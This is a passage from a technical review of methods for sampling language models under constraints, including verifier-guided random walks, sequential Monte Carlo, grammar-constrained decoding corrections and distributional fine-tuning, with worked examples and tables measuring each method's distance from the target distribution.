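The count of different strings is hard to interpret because a sampler with more correct completions has more chances to produce new ones. VGB had about 2,800 correct completions and guided decoding about 1,740, yet VGB produced only five more different strings. The base model's roughly 84 correct completions, which are exact samples from the target, already included 43 different strings. The natural comparison would be with the number of different strings in 2,800 exact samples. Rohatgi and colleagues could have counted these, since they drew 10,000 exact samples for the same prefix in their next experiment.

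Another measurement helps explain why erasing tokens works here. On a prefix that guided decoding completed correctly about half the time, the first irreparable mistake most often came at position 4, 5, 6 or 8 of 17, and the average estimated value fell soon afterwards. A sampler that can erase tokens can therefore use this drop as a signal to go back well before the end of the string.

The task and its code come from *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025). According to Rohatgi and colleagues, that paper proves the benefits of an exact verifier, which identifies the prefixes that still have valid completions, and finds that erasing tokens helps in practice when the verifier is a trained network. The user must set several parameters by hand to control when and how often its method erases tokens, whereas VGB calculates the probability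 of erasing from the values. Rohatgi and colleagues also count this method among those designed to obtain high reward, which may not preserve the base model's diversity.

### Comparing the positions of brackets

Rohatgi and colleagues could not estimate KL from frequencies in this task because there are too many possible strings. A 16-bracket prefix that leaves eight brackets open has 20,160 balanced completions, and one that leaves none open has 366,080. Ten draws per string, at about 400 moves per draw, would take between 80 million and 1.5 billion moves. One can calculate guided decoding's probabilities directly, adjusting for restarts, but for a random walk like VGB one has to count how often each string appears.

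As a proxy that takes less compute, the experiment compared histograms of the positions of opening brackets. One histogram came from 1,000 valid completions drawn from each sampler, and the other from 10,000 exact samples. The ℓ1 error is the sum of the absolute differences between the two. The comparison covered 12 prefixes that the base model completed correctly between 1% and 10% of the time.

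With fully trained values, VGB had a lower error than guided decoding on all 12 prefixes, with an average of 0.25 compared with 0.39. The gap was widest on a prefix where the errors were 0.18 and 0.54, and narrowest on one where they were 0.30 and 0.32. VGB's average error across all prefixes was lower from the fifth pass through the training data onwards.

The proxy ignores bracket type, even though these prefixes are unusual mainly in their bracket types. A sampler that got every position right but used only square brackets would have an error of zero. If the histogram gives the share of completions with an opening bracket at each of the 16 positions, noise alone could give an exact sampler an error of up to about 0.2, so some of VGB's errors may be mostly noise.

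Rejection sampling from the base model, which is exact, was not much slower on these prefixes. It took an average of 604 steps per valid completion, compared with 416 for VGB, and was faster on two of the 12 prefixes. VGB's speed advantage should be much larger for rarer constraints. With a success rate of one in 1,000, rejection sampling would need 17,000 steps for a completion of this length.

### Stopping at the first complete string

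In these experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues saved time by stopping VGB's walk at the first complete string, whereas the algorithm in the theorems runs for a fixed number of steps and may pass through many complete strings. They note that this change can bias the output, and they leave the size of the bias as an open question.

A task with two binary digits shows how the bias arises. Let the base model be uniform and the potential be 1 for every string, so that half of the target's strings start with 1. Suppose the estimated value is correct for the prefix 0 but twice too high for the prefix 1. From the empty text, the walk moves to 1 with probability 2/3. From there it erases the digit with probability 2/3 and finishes with probability 1/3. From the prefix 0, it erases or finishes with probability 1/2 each. The first complete string therefore starts with 1 with probability

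(2/3 · 1/3) ÷ (2/3 · 1/3 + 1/3 · 1/2) = 4/7.

This is closer to the correct 1/2 than guided decoding's 2/3, and a walk that continued past the first complete string would approach 1/2.

Treating each edge of the prefix tree as an electrical conductor extends the same calculation to longer strings. From a branching point, the chance that the walk first finishes in a given branch is proportional to that branch's conductance. If the branch's first edge has weight w and the rest has conductance C, the branch's conductance is 1/(1/w + 1/C). In the example, the conductances are 1/3 for the prefix 1 and 1/4 for the prefix 0, which again gives a ratio of 4 to 3.

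With exact values, the rule causes no bias, because the conductances of competing branches are in the same ratio as their target probabilities. The first complete string is therefore an exact sample. The walk takes H² moves on average to reach it, or 289 for the 17 tokens of a bracket completion. With the trained values, it took 393.

The bias is also small in the two hand-made examples from the proofs, so the shortcut keeps most of VGB's benefit there. In the a/b/c example with ε = 0.1, the walk usually returns to early choices many times before it finishes. As a result, when k symbols are still to come, the first complete string is biased towards a over b by a factor of only about 1 + 0.1/(k + 1), instead of 1.1 at every step. At 100 symbols, the reverse KL is 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.11 for guided decoding. In the lag example at the same length, it is about 0.05 nats, compared with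 12 for guided decoding.

Stopping at the first complete string may reduce accuracy more when VGB uses momentum. Momentum leaves the long-run distribution unchanged, so with the true potential for complete strings, both versions of VGB would eventually sample the target. Yet in the comparison of bracket positions, the version with momentum was about as inaccurate as guided decoding, although it had high accuracy and produced many different strings in the earlier test. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that there may be a fundamental trade-off between speed and accuracy. Early stopping is a simpler explanation, because a walk that rarely turns back reaches its first complete string in much the same way as guided decoding. Running both versions for a fixed, long time would show which explanation is right.

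### Sequential Monte Carlo with a known error

Given exact values, one can calculate the exact error of sequential Monte Carlo with N parallel texts for the earlier binary strings, whose potential is 2 raised to the number of ones. At each step, every text receives a random digit, with a weight of 4/3 for a 1 and 2/3 for a 0. If K of the N new digits are ones, each resampled text ends in 1 with probability 2K/(N + K). Averaging over K gives the probability of a 1 at each position in the final output, and the target probability is 2/3. The digits are independent, so this probability determines the distribution of the whole text.

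| Parallel texts N | Probability of a 1 | Total variation at 100 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.6652 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.66652 | 0.0013 |

With ten or more texts, the error is nearly proportional to 1/N. Zhu and Lu prove a bound with the same dependence on N but a much larger constant. In this task their L is 3/2 and the Bellman error is zero, so the bound guarantees a total variation of 0.013 only with about 45,000 texts, although 100 are enough to reach it.

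Sequential Monte Carlo is unnecessary when exact values are available. With N = 100, it generates 10,000 digits to produce one output that is still slightly biased, while guided decoding generates 100 digits to produce an exact sample.

Suppose instead that no useful estimate is available until the text is complete, so the sampler resamples only then. It draws N whole texts from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to its potential. For the eight strings of length 3, the total variation distance from the target is 0.125 with two texts, compared with 0.241 for the base model, and approaches 0.30/N as N grows. Longer strings need far more texts, because the strings most likely under the target become rare under the base model.

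### Samplers with the wrong long-run distribution

Tests on small known targets have also exposed Markov chain samplers that would miss their target however long they ran. In 2022 and 2023, several groups generated text by following the gradient of the target's log-probability with added random noise. A gradient requires a continuous space, but words correspond to isolated points in that space. Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, examined how three of these samplers, COLD, MuCoLa and SVS, handle this mismatch and concluded that none converges to its stated target in general.

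COLD, MuCoLa and SVS all write the target as exp(−U(x))/Z, where U is the energy. COLD treats exp(−U) as a density over the whole space, including points that correspond to no word. MuCoLa takes a noisy gradient step, then moves to the nearest word. SVS divides the space into cells, one around each word, and assumes all cells have the same volume under a Gaussian distribution. The correct volumes are infeasible to compute for a real vocabulary.

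For a single token with two possible values, −1 and +1, MuCoLa and COLD can give different output probabilities for energies that define the same target. The energies −x/2 and −x³/2 both give +1 a target probability of 0.731, because x³ equals x at both points, but the second has a gradient three times as large there. With a step size of 1, MuCoLa produces +1 with long-run probability 0.68 for the first energy and 0.91 for the second. Adding a multiple of x² to −x/2 doesn't change the target either, since x² is 1 at both points. But if the sign of x determines the output, COLD's density gives +1 a probability of 0.69 when the added term is x²/2 and 0.84 when it is x²/8.

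Du and colleagues tested all three samplers on a longer string of such tokens, arranged in a ring with an interaction between neighbours. They could compute the target exactly for short rings. They computed MuCoLa's long-run distribution without sampling noise from its matrix of transition probabilities, and estimated COLD's distribution from a million samples. COLD was far from the target, while MuCoLa came fairly close for some step sizes but was not exact for any. SVS was exact, but only because the two cells are mirror images of each other, which is not true of the words in a real language model.

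This explains why a test with two symmetric symbols can be too easy. SVS would have passed it, even though its central assumption fails for ordinary vocabularies. Adding a third symbol off-centre would have made the cells unequal.

To correct MuCoLa, Du and colleagues replaced the move to the nearest word with a random choice among actual words that favors those close to the end of the gradient step. They then accept or reject each move with a Metropolis–Hastings step, which makes the target the long-run distribution. This correction does not determine how long the walk takes to reach the target. It also does not guarantee better text, since the earlier samplers' errors might have been useful. In their text generation experiments, however, the corrected samplers generally produced more fluent text and met the control objectives better.

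## Experiments on grammar-constrained decoding

Software often needs a language model's output to follow a grammar, for example so that it can read the output as JSON (a common data format) or run it as a database query. The usual method is local masking. At each step, the decoder removes every token that would make a valid text impossible, renormalises the remaining probabilities and samples from them. Every finished text is valid and takes a single pass to generate, but masking does not generally sample from the filtered distribution, as an example with only 17 valid strings shows.

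### The 17-string grammar

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of the problem and introduced a grammar that allows 00000 and the 16 binary strings of length 5 that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this grammar to a base model that gives all 32 binary strings of length 5 equal probability. The target then gives each of the 17 valid strings probability 1/17.

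Masking allows both digits in the first position, because each can lead to a valid string, so it picks 0 half the time. After a 0, the only allowed digit is another 0, and the string always becomes 00000. After a 1, every digit is allowed. Masking therefore gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 and each of the other strings 1/32. The two distances are

total variation = 1/2 − 1/17 = 15/34 ≈ 0.44,

forward KL = 1/17 · log(2/17) + 16/17 · log(32/17) ≈ 0.47 nats.

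The error arises entirely at the first digit. Under the base model, the prefix 0 leads to a valid string with probability 1/16, and the prefix 1 always does. Multiplying each digit's base probability by this probability of validity gives 1/32 and 1/2, a ratio of 1 to 16, so 0 gets its correct probability of 1/17. The probability of validity is the value function for a 0/1 potential. Park and colleagues call it expected future grammaticality, and later work calls it future validity. Masking in effect replaces every positive value with 1.

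Here the bias arises because the two first digits have different numbers of valid completions. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives an example where the numbers are equal and the bias comes from the base model. The only valid strings are *a* and *ba*. The model starts with *b* 40% of the time, but then continues with *a* only 1% of the time. After starting with *a*, it stops 10% of the time. Masking produces *ba* with probability 0.4, although its target probability is 0.004/0.064, or about 0.06. Counting the strings in a grammar is therefore not enough to correct the mask for a real language model.

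### Four ways to correct the mask

Park and colleagues proposed an algorithm called adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp). It starts with a value of 1 for every prefix that can still become valid, so it draws the first sample with ordinary masking. After each sample, it works backwards through the text, setting the values of forbidden next tokens to 0 and recomputing each prefix's value as the average of its next tokens' values, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The next sample uses the new values. The estimates are never too low, and Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the exact values.

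In the 17-string example, ASAp produces 00000 with probability 1/2 on each sample until that string first appears. The values of 0000, 000, 00 and 0 then become exact (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16), and all later samples follow the target. On average, the first 100 samples include 00000 about 6.8 times, compared with 5.9 for an exact sampler. In a large grammar, the same excess can arise at every branch that ASAp has not yet explored.

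*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) avoids this early bias. Its algorithm, CARS, also records forbidden tokens and removes their probability from later draws. But it doesn't mask tokens after prefixes it hasn't visited, so a draw can become invalid there, and CARS then discards the whole text. The texts it has not yet ruled out keep their relative base probabilities, so every accepted text, including the first, is an exact sample from the target. As the record grows, CARS rejects fewer draws.

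Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, use a Markov chain instead. They generate a text with masking, cut it at a random position and regenerate the rest, again with masking. They then accept or reject the new text with a Metropolis–Hastings step, which does not require Z. The "restart" version always cuts at the beginning, the "uniform" version cuts at each position with equal probability, and the "priority" version is more likely to cut where the model is uncertain.

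The restart chain's error on the 17 strings can be calculated exactly. The chain always accepts a move from 00000 to another string, but accepts the reverse move only one time in 16. Each step multiplies the total variation distance by 15/32.

| Method | Total variation | Generations per string |
|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 0.441 | 1 |
| Restart chain, 2 steps | 0.097 | 3 |
| Restart chain, 5 steps | 0.010 | 6 |
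| Restart chain, 10 steps | 0.0002 | 11 |
| Uniform chain, 10 steps | 0.17 | 1 full, 10 mostly partial |
| Rejection sampling | 0 | 1.9 on average |

The uniform chain is slower because it can undo a bad first digit only by cutting before it, which happens in one step in six. Simple rejection sampling is the best choice here, since more than half of the base model's strings are valid. The example shows the bias clearly, but it is too easy a problem to show when the more elaborate methods are worth the extra computation.

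Özgü and colleagues estimate the values before generation starts. Their method, SHIM, uses the internal state of the parser, the program that already tracks which tokens the grammar allows. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unmasked texts from the base model and record at every token the states of the parser and the lexer, which tracks partly written words. They then train a small model to predict from these states and the next token whether the finished text will be valid. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction.

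This would work well in the 17-string example. About 500 of the 1,000 strings would start with 0, and about 31 of those would be valid, which is enough to estimate the value of the prefix 0 to within roughly 17%. But prefixes with the same parser state can have different values, because the language model may continue them differently, and more training data would not remove the resulting error.

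### Tests with an exact target

*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng et al., 2026) studies masking combined with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a larger model checks them. The rule for accepting or rejecting tokens gives the output exactly the larger model's distribution. When both models are masked, the same rule reproduces the larger model's masked distribution, so generation is faster but has the same bias as ordinary masked decoding. In 33 combinations of model and grammar, the total variation distance between the samples and the calculated masked distribution was at most 0.007.

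Nie and colleagues then measured masking against targets they could compute. In one task, a string has 30 bits with at most 15 ones, and the base model makes each bit 1 with probability 0.7. An automaton with 496 states gives the exact target distribution over the 614 million valid strings. The total variation distance between the masking distribution and the target is 0.909. Masking makes the first bit 1 with probability 0.70 instead of the correct 0.482. Masked strings usually reach 15 ones too early, so the remaining bits must be zeros. Only 0.6% of strings have fewer than 15 ones under masking, compared with 38% under the target.

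Another task compares estimates of the values. Its valid texts are the 988 balanced strings with one type of bracket, at most 16 characters and at most three levels of nesting, and its base model is a toy model. One-step lookahead estimates the value of a candidate token as the probability that the token after it will also be allowed. One version reuses probabilities the model has already computed, while the full version runs the model again for each candidate. Another method samples random completions and estimates the value as the share that are valid. Nie and colleagues measured the distances using 10,000 strings per method.

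| Estimate of the value | Total variation | Extra model runs per token |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 (local masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One-step lookahead, cheap | 0.359 | 0 |
| One-step lookahead, full | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| 4 random completions per candidate | 0.047 | 43 |
| 8 random completions per candidate | 0.018 | 86 |
| 64 random completions per candidate | 0.036 | 692 |
| Exact values, computed in advance | 0.014 | 0 |

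The 0.014 for exact values is sampling noise, because their true distance is zero. Each row for random completions comes from a single random set of value estimates, so the table doesn't show that 64 completions are worse than eight. Masking made the strings too deeply nested and too long, averaging 5.85 characters instead of 2.77.

The target can also be known exactly for a real language model if the grammar allows only a short list of texts. Nie and colleagues computed the probability of every valid text under Qwen3-8B for five small JSON formats. For the four formats with 3 to 24 valid texts, masking had a total variation distance from the target of 0.17 to 0.68. For the fifth, with 2,000 valid texts, the distance was 0.24. Exact values reduced the distance to zero, apart from rounding error. In one format, a status field should be "error" about 9% of the time, but masking produced it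 27% of the time.

Using the exact values in a working speculative decoder reduced the average total variation across the four smaller formats from 0.350 to 0.017, while speed fell from 92 to 81 tokens per second. So the correction itself adds little to the running time once the values are known. For an open-ended format with free text, nobody can list the values in advance. The low-compute lookahead is not a reliable substitute. In a separate test with a simple character-level model, it increased the error for three of four JSON formats, in one case from 0.84 to 0.88.

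The largest gap that Nie and colleagues report is for the 988 bracket strings with Qwen3-8B as the base model, where the total variation distance between masking and the target is 0.99995. The model almost never produces a balanced string under this prompt, and when it does, the string is almost always empty. The target therefore gives nearly all its probability to the empty string, which masking produces only about once in 19,000 attempts. Ten steps of the restart chain would leave the total variation above 0.999, because the chain would almost never propose the empty string. Rejection sampling would need about 70 million draws per accepted string.

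### Tests with an estimated target

For realistic grammars, the researchers had to estimate the distance from the target, and each estimate has its own blind spots. Park and colleagues tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on 36 problems. In 15 of them, the model writes short programs that manipulate text, and in another 15 it writes formulas over four-bit numbers. The other six ask for the grammatical structure of English sentences. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem with each method and scored them by

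KL(sampler‖base model) = KL(sampler‖target) − log Z.

Differences between these scores are therefore differences in reverse KL, but the sampler's probabilities had to be estimated from how often each text appeared in windows of 500 samples. These frequencies have an entropy of at most log 500, or 6.2 nats. If the target's entropy is much higher, nearly all 500 texts will be different whichever sampler produced them, and even an exact sampler will appear far from the target.

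ASAp approached the target quickly on some problems, but on others it had barely improved after 2,000 samples. On one slow problem, both methods were far from the target, but masking had a lower KL divergence. This was because masking happened to favour the most likely text, and reverse KL only lightly penalises missing other texts. Better convergence tended to go with more correct programs. On a problem where ASAp converged quickly, it solved the task in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, while masking solved it in 12. On the slow problem, ASAp solved the task in 69 samples and masking in 363.

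Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on problems from the same three families, using the same kind of score. After ten steps, the restart chain had reduced the score by an average factor of 5.1 relative to masking, compared with 2.4 for the priority chain and 2.1 for the uniform chain. The restart chain's advantage surprised them, since that chain keeps nothing from the previous text. It has the same advantage in the 17-string example, because a restart can always undo a bad first token. The factors are not necessarily ratios of distances, because the score as they define it still includes −log Z.

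Özgü and colleagues estimated forward KL instead. They drew 1,000 texts from Mistral-7B, kept the valid ones and compared the relative probabilities that the base model and each method gave these texts. The table averages their results across 14 grammars for formulas over four-bit numbers.

| Method | Estimated forward KL (nats) | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
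| SHIM with a small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM with logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM using only the next token | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The limit of 100 samples puts ASAp at a disadvantage, because it often needs thousands to converge. On database queries, where Özgü and colleagues tested only four grammars, SHIM's results were mixed. Masking was closer to the target than any version of SHIM on the only query that combined several tables. But ASAp was impractical there, because it took about 84 minutes to produce a single sample with the full query grammar.

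They also renormalise both distributions over the valid texts they drew, so their measure ignores the probability that a sampler gives to all other texts. This reduces the KL by −log of the sampler's total probability for the drawn texts. The error can hide the failure that motivated this research. In Park and colleagues' original version of the 17-string example, the base model gives 00000 a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, but masking produces it about half the time. The string would almost certainly not be among 1,000 draws, so the measure would miss about half of masking's output.

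In a separate comparison of running time, Özgü and colleagues found that the Markov chain took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid text. CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long to return its first valid text and rejected 44–62% of its attempts. They did not measure distance from the target in this comparison, though for CARS it is zero. When valid texts are rare, CARS needs much more computation, and so does SHIM's preparation. If only 0.4% of the base model's texts are valid, 1,000 draws give SHIM about four valid examples to learn from.

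### When the bias matters

Masking approximates the target distribution well when the base model usually produces valid text. Masking never reduces the probability of an allowed token, so every valid text x keeps at least its base probability p0(x). Its target probability is p0(x)/Z, where Z is the base model's total probability of producing valid text. The total shortfall over all valid texts is therefore at most 1 − Z, and so is the total variation distance between the masked and target distributions. In the 17-string example, the bound is 0.47 and the actual distance is 0.44. If a model follows a format 95% of the time, the distance is at most 0.05. Even if it follows the format only half the time, rejection sampling needs two draws on average. More complex corrections are thus mainly useful when the base model rarely produces valid text.

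One such use is producing initial inputs for fuzzing, which finds bugs by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing works better when the initial inputs are valid and exercise different parts of the program. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for test files for the SQLite database, only 2 of 500 were valid. They then generated 100 valid files with each method and gave each set to a standard fuzzer for five one-hour trials. The fuzzer reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code with files from masking, 29.9% with ASAp and 33.7% with ten steps of the priority chain. For a library that reads XML files, the figures were 10.7%, 11.1% and 12.8%.

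These results support correction, but not the idea that being closer to the target always produces better tests. Among the three versions of the chain, those with lower KL reached fewer branches, although the differences were small. The language model's own distribution is not designed to cover as much of a program as possible. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the priority chain explores variants of the same text, which may suit fuzzing better. They used only one language model and two programs, with one prompt for each.

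Exact sampling is becoming more practical for this purpose. Parys and colleagues report that an older adaptive method, which learns only from the invalid texts it has drawn, still rejected more than 99% of its attempts after 1,000 samples in some fuzzing tasks. CARS reduced the rejection rate to 70–95% after 100 samples, or about 3 to 20 attempts per valid file. Its files also gave better coverage than those from approximate methods.

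The frequencies can matter too, for instance if a researcher generates JSON records to estimate the probability a model assigns to an error. Masking would triple that estimate in Nie and colleagues' status example. Most applications, however, need only one good output, and for these the filtered distribution may not be the right target. In the bracket task with Qwen3-8B, an exact sampler would nearly always return an empty string, which is valid but useless to someone who wants brackets.

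*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to produce useful outputs under a grammar and judges it by task performance. The reward combines the output's probability under the original model with how well that model can reconstruct the input from the output. At test time, the trained model masks tokens the grammar forbids and always takes the most likely allowed token. On average, it scored 9.8 points higher than the untrained model with the same decoding. On two of three tasks, it matched or outperformed methods that approximate the filtered distribution by generating ten times as much text. Rewarding only the output's probability under the original model sometimes gave worse results than no training, so high probability under the target was not a reliable sign of quality.

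## Experiments with word constraints on pretrained models

A task that requires a text to contain a given word, such as "amazing", keeps most of the advantages of toy strings but uses a real language model as the base. The potential φ is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 otherwise. One pass through the model gives the base probability p0 of any text, and a string search gives φ, so researchers can compute p0 · φ exactly. They can also draw exact samples from the filtered distribution by rejection sampling.

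The only unknown in the target distribution is its normalizing constant, Z. Pachet and Roy proved that computing Z is intractable for autoregressive models in general, even with a simple constraint, so researchers have to estimate it.

### The error of an estimated Z

Z is the probability that a text from the base model contains the word, so the natural estimate is the share of N base samples that contain it. The relative standard error is about 1/√h, where h is the number of samples with the word. If the word appears in one text in 1,000 and N is a million, h is about 1,000 and the error is about 3%.

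An estimate of Z that is 3% too high makes log Z too high by 0.03 nats. This lowers every sampler's measured forward KL by 0.03 nats and raises its reverse KL by the same amount, so the ranking of the samplers does not change. The error is also small compared with the base model's own forward KL from a filtered distribution, which is −log Z, or 6.9 nats here.

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) lists the frequencies of nine words in texts from GPT-2. The table applies the formula to five of these frequencies, assuming a million samples.

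| Word | Share of GPT-2's texts | Expected texts with the word | Relative error of Z | Base model's forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.7% | 7,000 | 1.2% | 5.0 |
| amazing | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.2% | 6.9 |
| Paris | 0.05% | 500 | 4.5% | 7.6 |
| Vampire | 0.009% | 90 | 11% | 9.3 |
| amusing | 0.006% | 60 | 13% | 9.7 |

Reported frequencies of "amazing" differ by far more than the sampling error. In a separate experiment, Khalifa and colleagues found the word in 4,600 of a million texts from GPT-2, not in 1,000. *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis (Korbak, 2024), gives its frequency as one in 10,000. Differences in text length or sampling settings could explain this, since a longer text has more chances to contain the word. Because Z is specific to one exact set-up, taking it from another could shift every KL by as much as log 46, or 3.8 nats.

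### Reinforcement learning on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues gave GPT-2 17 constraints. Nine required a single word, four required at least one word from a list on a topic such as politics, and four required a classifier to assign the text to a class such as "very positive". They compared four ways of training a generator:

- REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for texts that satisfy the constraint and 0 for the rest.
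- REINFORCE with p0 · φ as the reward.
- PPO with a KL penalty, following an earlier paper by Ziegler and others.
- Their own method, generation with distributional control (GDC), which trains the generator with DPG.

GDC changes when DPG replaces its proposal distribution q. Parshakova and colleagues had used a validation set for that decision, but here there was none. GDC instead estimates the forward KL of the current generator π and of q, and replaces q with π when π is closer to the target. The estimate is

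forward KL of π = −log Z + (1/Z) · average of [w(x) · log(p0(x) · φ(x) / π(x))],

where the texts x come from q and w(x) = p0(x) · φ(x) / q(x). Texts with zero potential contribute nothing. The average of w(x) alone estimates Z, and GDC averages this estimate over the whole training run to reduce its noise.

At the start, the proposal q is the base model, so w(x) is 1 for texts that satisfy the constraint and 0 for the rest. The formula then averages log(p0(x)/π(x)) over exact samples and subtracts log Z. Training starts slowly when the word is rare. At the frequency in the table, a batch of 2,048 base texts contains "Vampire" only 0.2 times on average, so most batches give the generator no training signal. In a test with three words of different rarity, updating the proposal sped up training, especially for rarer words. Total variation worked about as well as forward KL for deciding when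 to update.

Across the 17 constraints, GDC ended closest to the target in forward KL and was the most stable method. It did not yet fully satisfy the constraints when training stopped after 30,000 steps. REINFORCE reached its maximum reward early but moved very far from GPT-2. PPO with the penalty satisfied the constraints slightly more often than GDC, but its texts were less diverse and its training was unstable.

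The methods failed in different ways on "very positive". All 10,000 samples from REINFORCE with p0 · φ as the reward were the same sentence, which thanks readers for supporting journalism. Of the 10,000 samples from PPO, 4,418 were that sentence and 3,560 were another. The examples from plain REINFORCE each appeared only once, but they consisted of words such as "quality" and "performance" repeated over and over, so a count of distinct texts would not have revealed the failure.

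Both REINFORCE methods produced what their objectives reward. With a 0/1 reward, any distribution over texts that satisfy the constraint is optimal, however strange the texts are. With p0 · φ as the reward, the optimum is to always produce the single most likely text that satisfies the constraint. PPO's collapse is different, because its target keeps the base model's relative probabilities among texts with equal reward. Two sentences could make up 80% of samples from that target only if they were already extremely common among GPT-2's very positive texts, so PPO almost certainly missed its target.

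Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 could learn the filtered distribution from exact samples. They spent about 48 hours collecting a million samples from the base model, of which 4,600 contained "amazing". They fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 4,100 of these and kept 500 for validation. The model with the lowest validation loss used the word in only 56% of its texts. Further training raised that share but also the validation loss, which indicates that the model was memorising its training texts. It may have failed to learn the distribution because the training set was small, rather than because of a limit of the network.

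### When half of the texts should have a property

The same framework covers targets that require a property in only some of the texts. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia biographies, and 7.4% of the resulting model's outputs were about women. They set a target of 50%. The distribution that meets this proportion and stays closest to the fine-tuned model in KL divergence is a reward-tilted target, with a potential of e^λ for biographies of women and 1 for the rest. The odds that a biography is about a woman must rise from 0.074/0.926 to 1, so e^λ = 12.5.

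GDC reached 36.7%, so its total variation from the target was at least 0.13. This bound requires no estimate of Z. When Khalifa and colleagues also required every biography to be about a scientist, only 74.7% of the output met that requirement, so the total variation was at least 0.25.

### Smaller batches and less noise

Korbak repeated the comparison on six constraints, including "amazing" and "WikiLeaks", and added a correction to DPG. When the samples come from the generator itself, DPG's average weight is Z. The correction subtracts Z from every weight, which leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy. Once the generator matches the target, each update is exactly zero, rather than zero only on average.

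REINFORCE and PPO with the penalty again satisfied the constraints but reduced diversity. The corrected DPG ended closer to the target than the original and satisfied the constraints slightly more often. For the "amazing" constraint and batches of 256 texts, the corrected method reached a 50% satisfaction rate after a million samples, while the original never did.

At Korbak's base frequency of one in 10,000, a million base samples would contain about 100 exact samples from the target. Training therefore saves computation only for someone who wants more than about 100 samples and can accept approximate ones.

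### Filtering the trained generator's output

A generator that uses the word 56% of the time can still satisfy the constraint every time if one discards its failures. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, study this combination and measure how close it comes to the target. Let A be the share of the generator's texts that contain the word. Discarding the others divides the probability of each remaining text by A. It follows that

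forward KL before filtering = forward KL after filtering − log A.

The fine-tuned GPT-2 produced the word in 56% of its texts, so −log 0.56 = 0.58 nats of its forward KL came from the probability it gave to texts without the word. Filtering out those texts would remove this part of the KL and take an average of 1.8 draws per text kept. The remaining KL would come from errors in the relative probabilities of texts that contain the word.

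Kim and colleagues used Gemma-2B, a small open model, and texts of 30 tokens that had to contain "amazing". The base model met this constraint once in 435 texts. They compared four generators:

- Prompting: the base model with an instruction to use the word.
- Supervised fine-tuning on base samples that contain the word.
- DPG starting from the base model.
- DPG with the prompted model supplying the first proposals.

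With a budget of 800,000 samples, supervised fine-tuning had only about 1,800 texts to train on, and its forward KL soon stopped improving. DPG did better because its generator produced more texts with the word as it improved. Starting from the prompted model gave the best results. It raised the share of texts with the word from 0.23% to 41.6%, so each accepted text took 2.4 draws on average instead of 435, with little distortion of the target.

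Prompting alone often satisfied the constraint, but its filtered output was far from the target. In exact samples, "amazing" appeared fairly evenly throughout the text, while the prompted model usually put it near the beginning. In the table, Self-BLEU measures how much the texts overlap with one another in five-token sequences, and the last column measures how similar they are in meaning.

| Source of the texts | Self-BLEU | Similarity of meaning |
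|---|---|---|
| Exact samples | 0.032 | 0.365 |
| DPG, filtered | 0.040 | 0.372 |
| Prompting, filtered | 0.156 | 0.488 |

A uniform distribution over binary strings could not have revealed this bias, because instructions have no effect on it. Without the exact samples, it would also be hard to tell whether the prompt caused the early uses of "amazing" or whether they are normal for short texts containing that word.

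Kim and colleagues obtained similar results with a constraint based on a classifier. The constraint required a story with a negative opening to have a very positive ending. GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories met it in 0.5% of cases, and training raised the rate to 30.6%. The prompted model turned the story positive too early, just as it had used "amazing" too early.

Filtering a trained generator never gives the exact target distribution, because the generator's relative probabilities stay wrong. A Metropolis–Hastings step could correct them in the long run, but Kim and colleagues found that it converged very slowly because each move requires at least one accepted text. The error in Z also matters more as the forward KL shrinks. If the true forward KL after filtering were 0.1 nats, an error of 0.03 in log Z would be 30% of it.

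### Bounding log Z from both sides

Counting the base samples that contain the word does not work well when hardly any do. Zhao and colleagues instead use the sampler under test to bound log Z from below and above.

The lower bound averages the logarithms of the sampler's estimates of Z over several runs, and its expected value is at most log Z. The upper bound is computed the same way, except that an exact sample from the target replaces one of the sampler's K parallel texts. In sequential Monte Carlo, this text must be kept at every resampling step, while the others continue as usual. Including the exact sample raises the estimates enough that the expected average is at least log Z.

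With K = 1 and no resampling, the two averages are

lower bound = log Z − reverse KL, and upper bound = log Z + forward KL.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds on log Z is then exactly the sum of the two KLs. For the eight binary strings with the uniform base model as the sampler, the bounds are 1.040 and 1.386, and the true log Z is 1.216. The gap of 0.347 is the sum of the base model's two KLs in the first section's table, 0.170 and 0.177.

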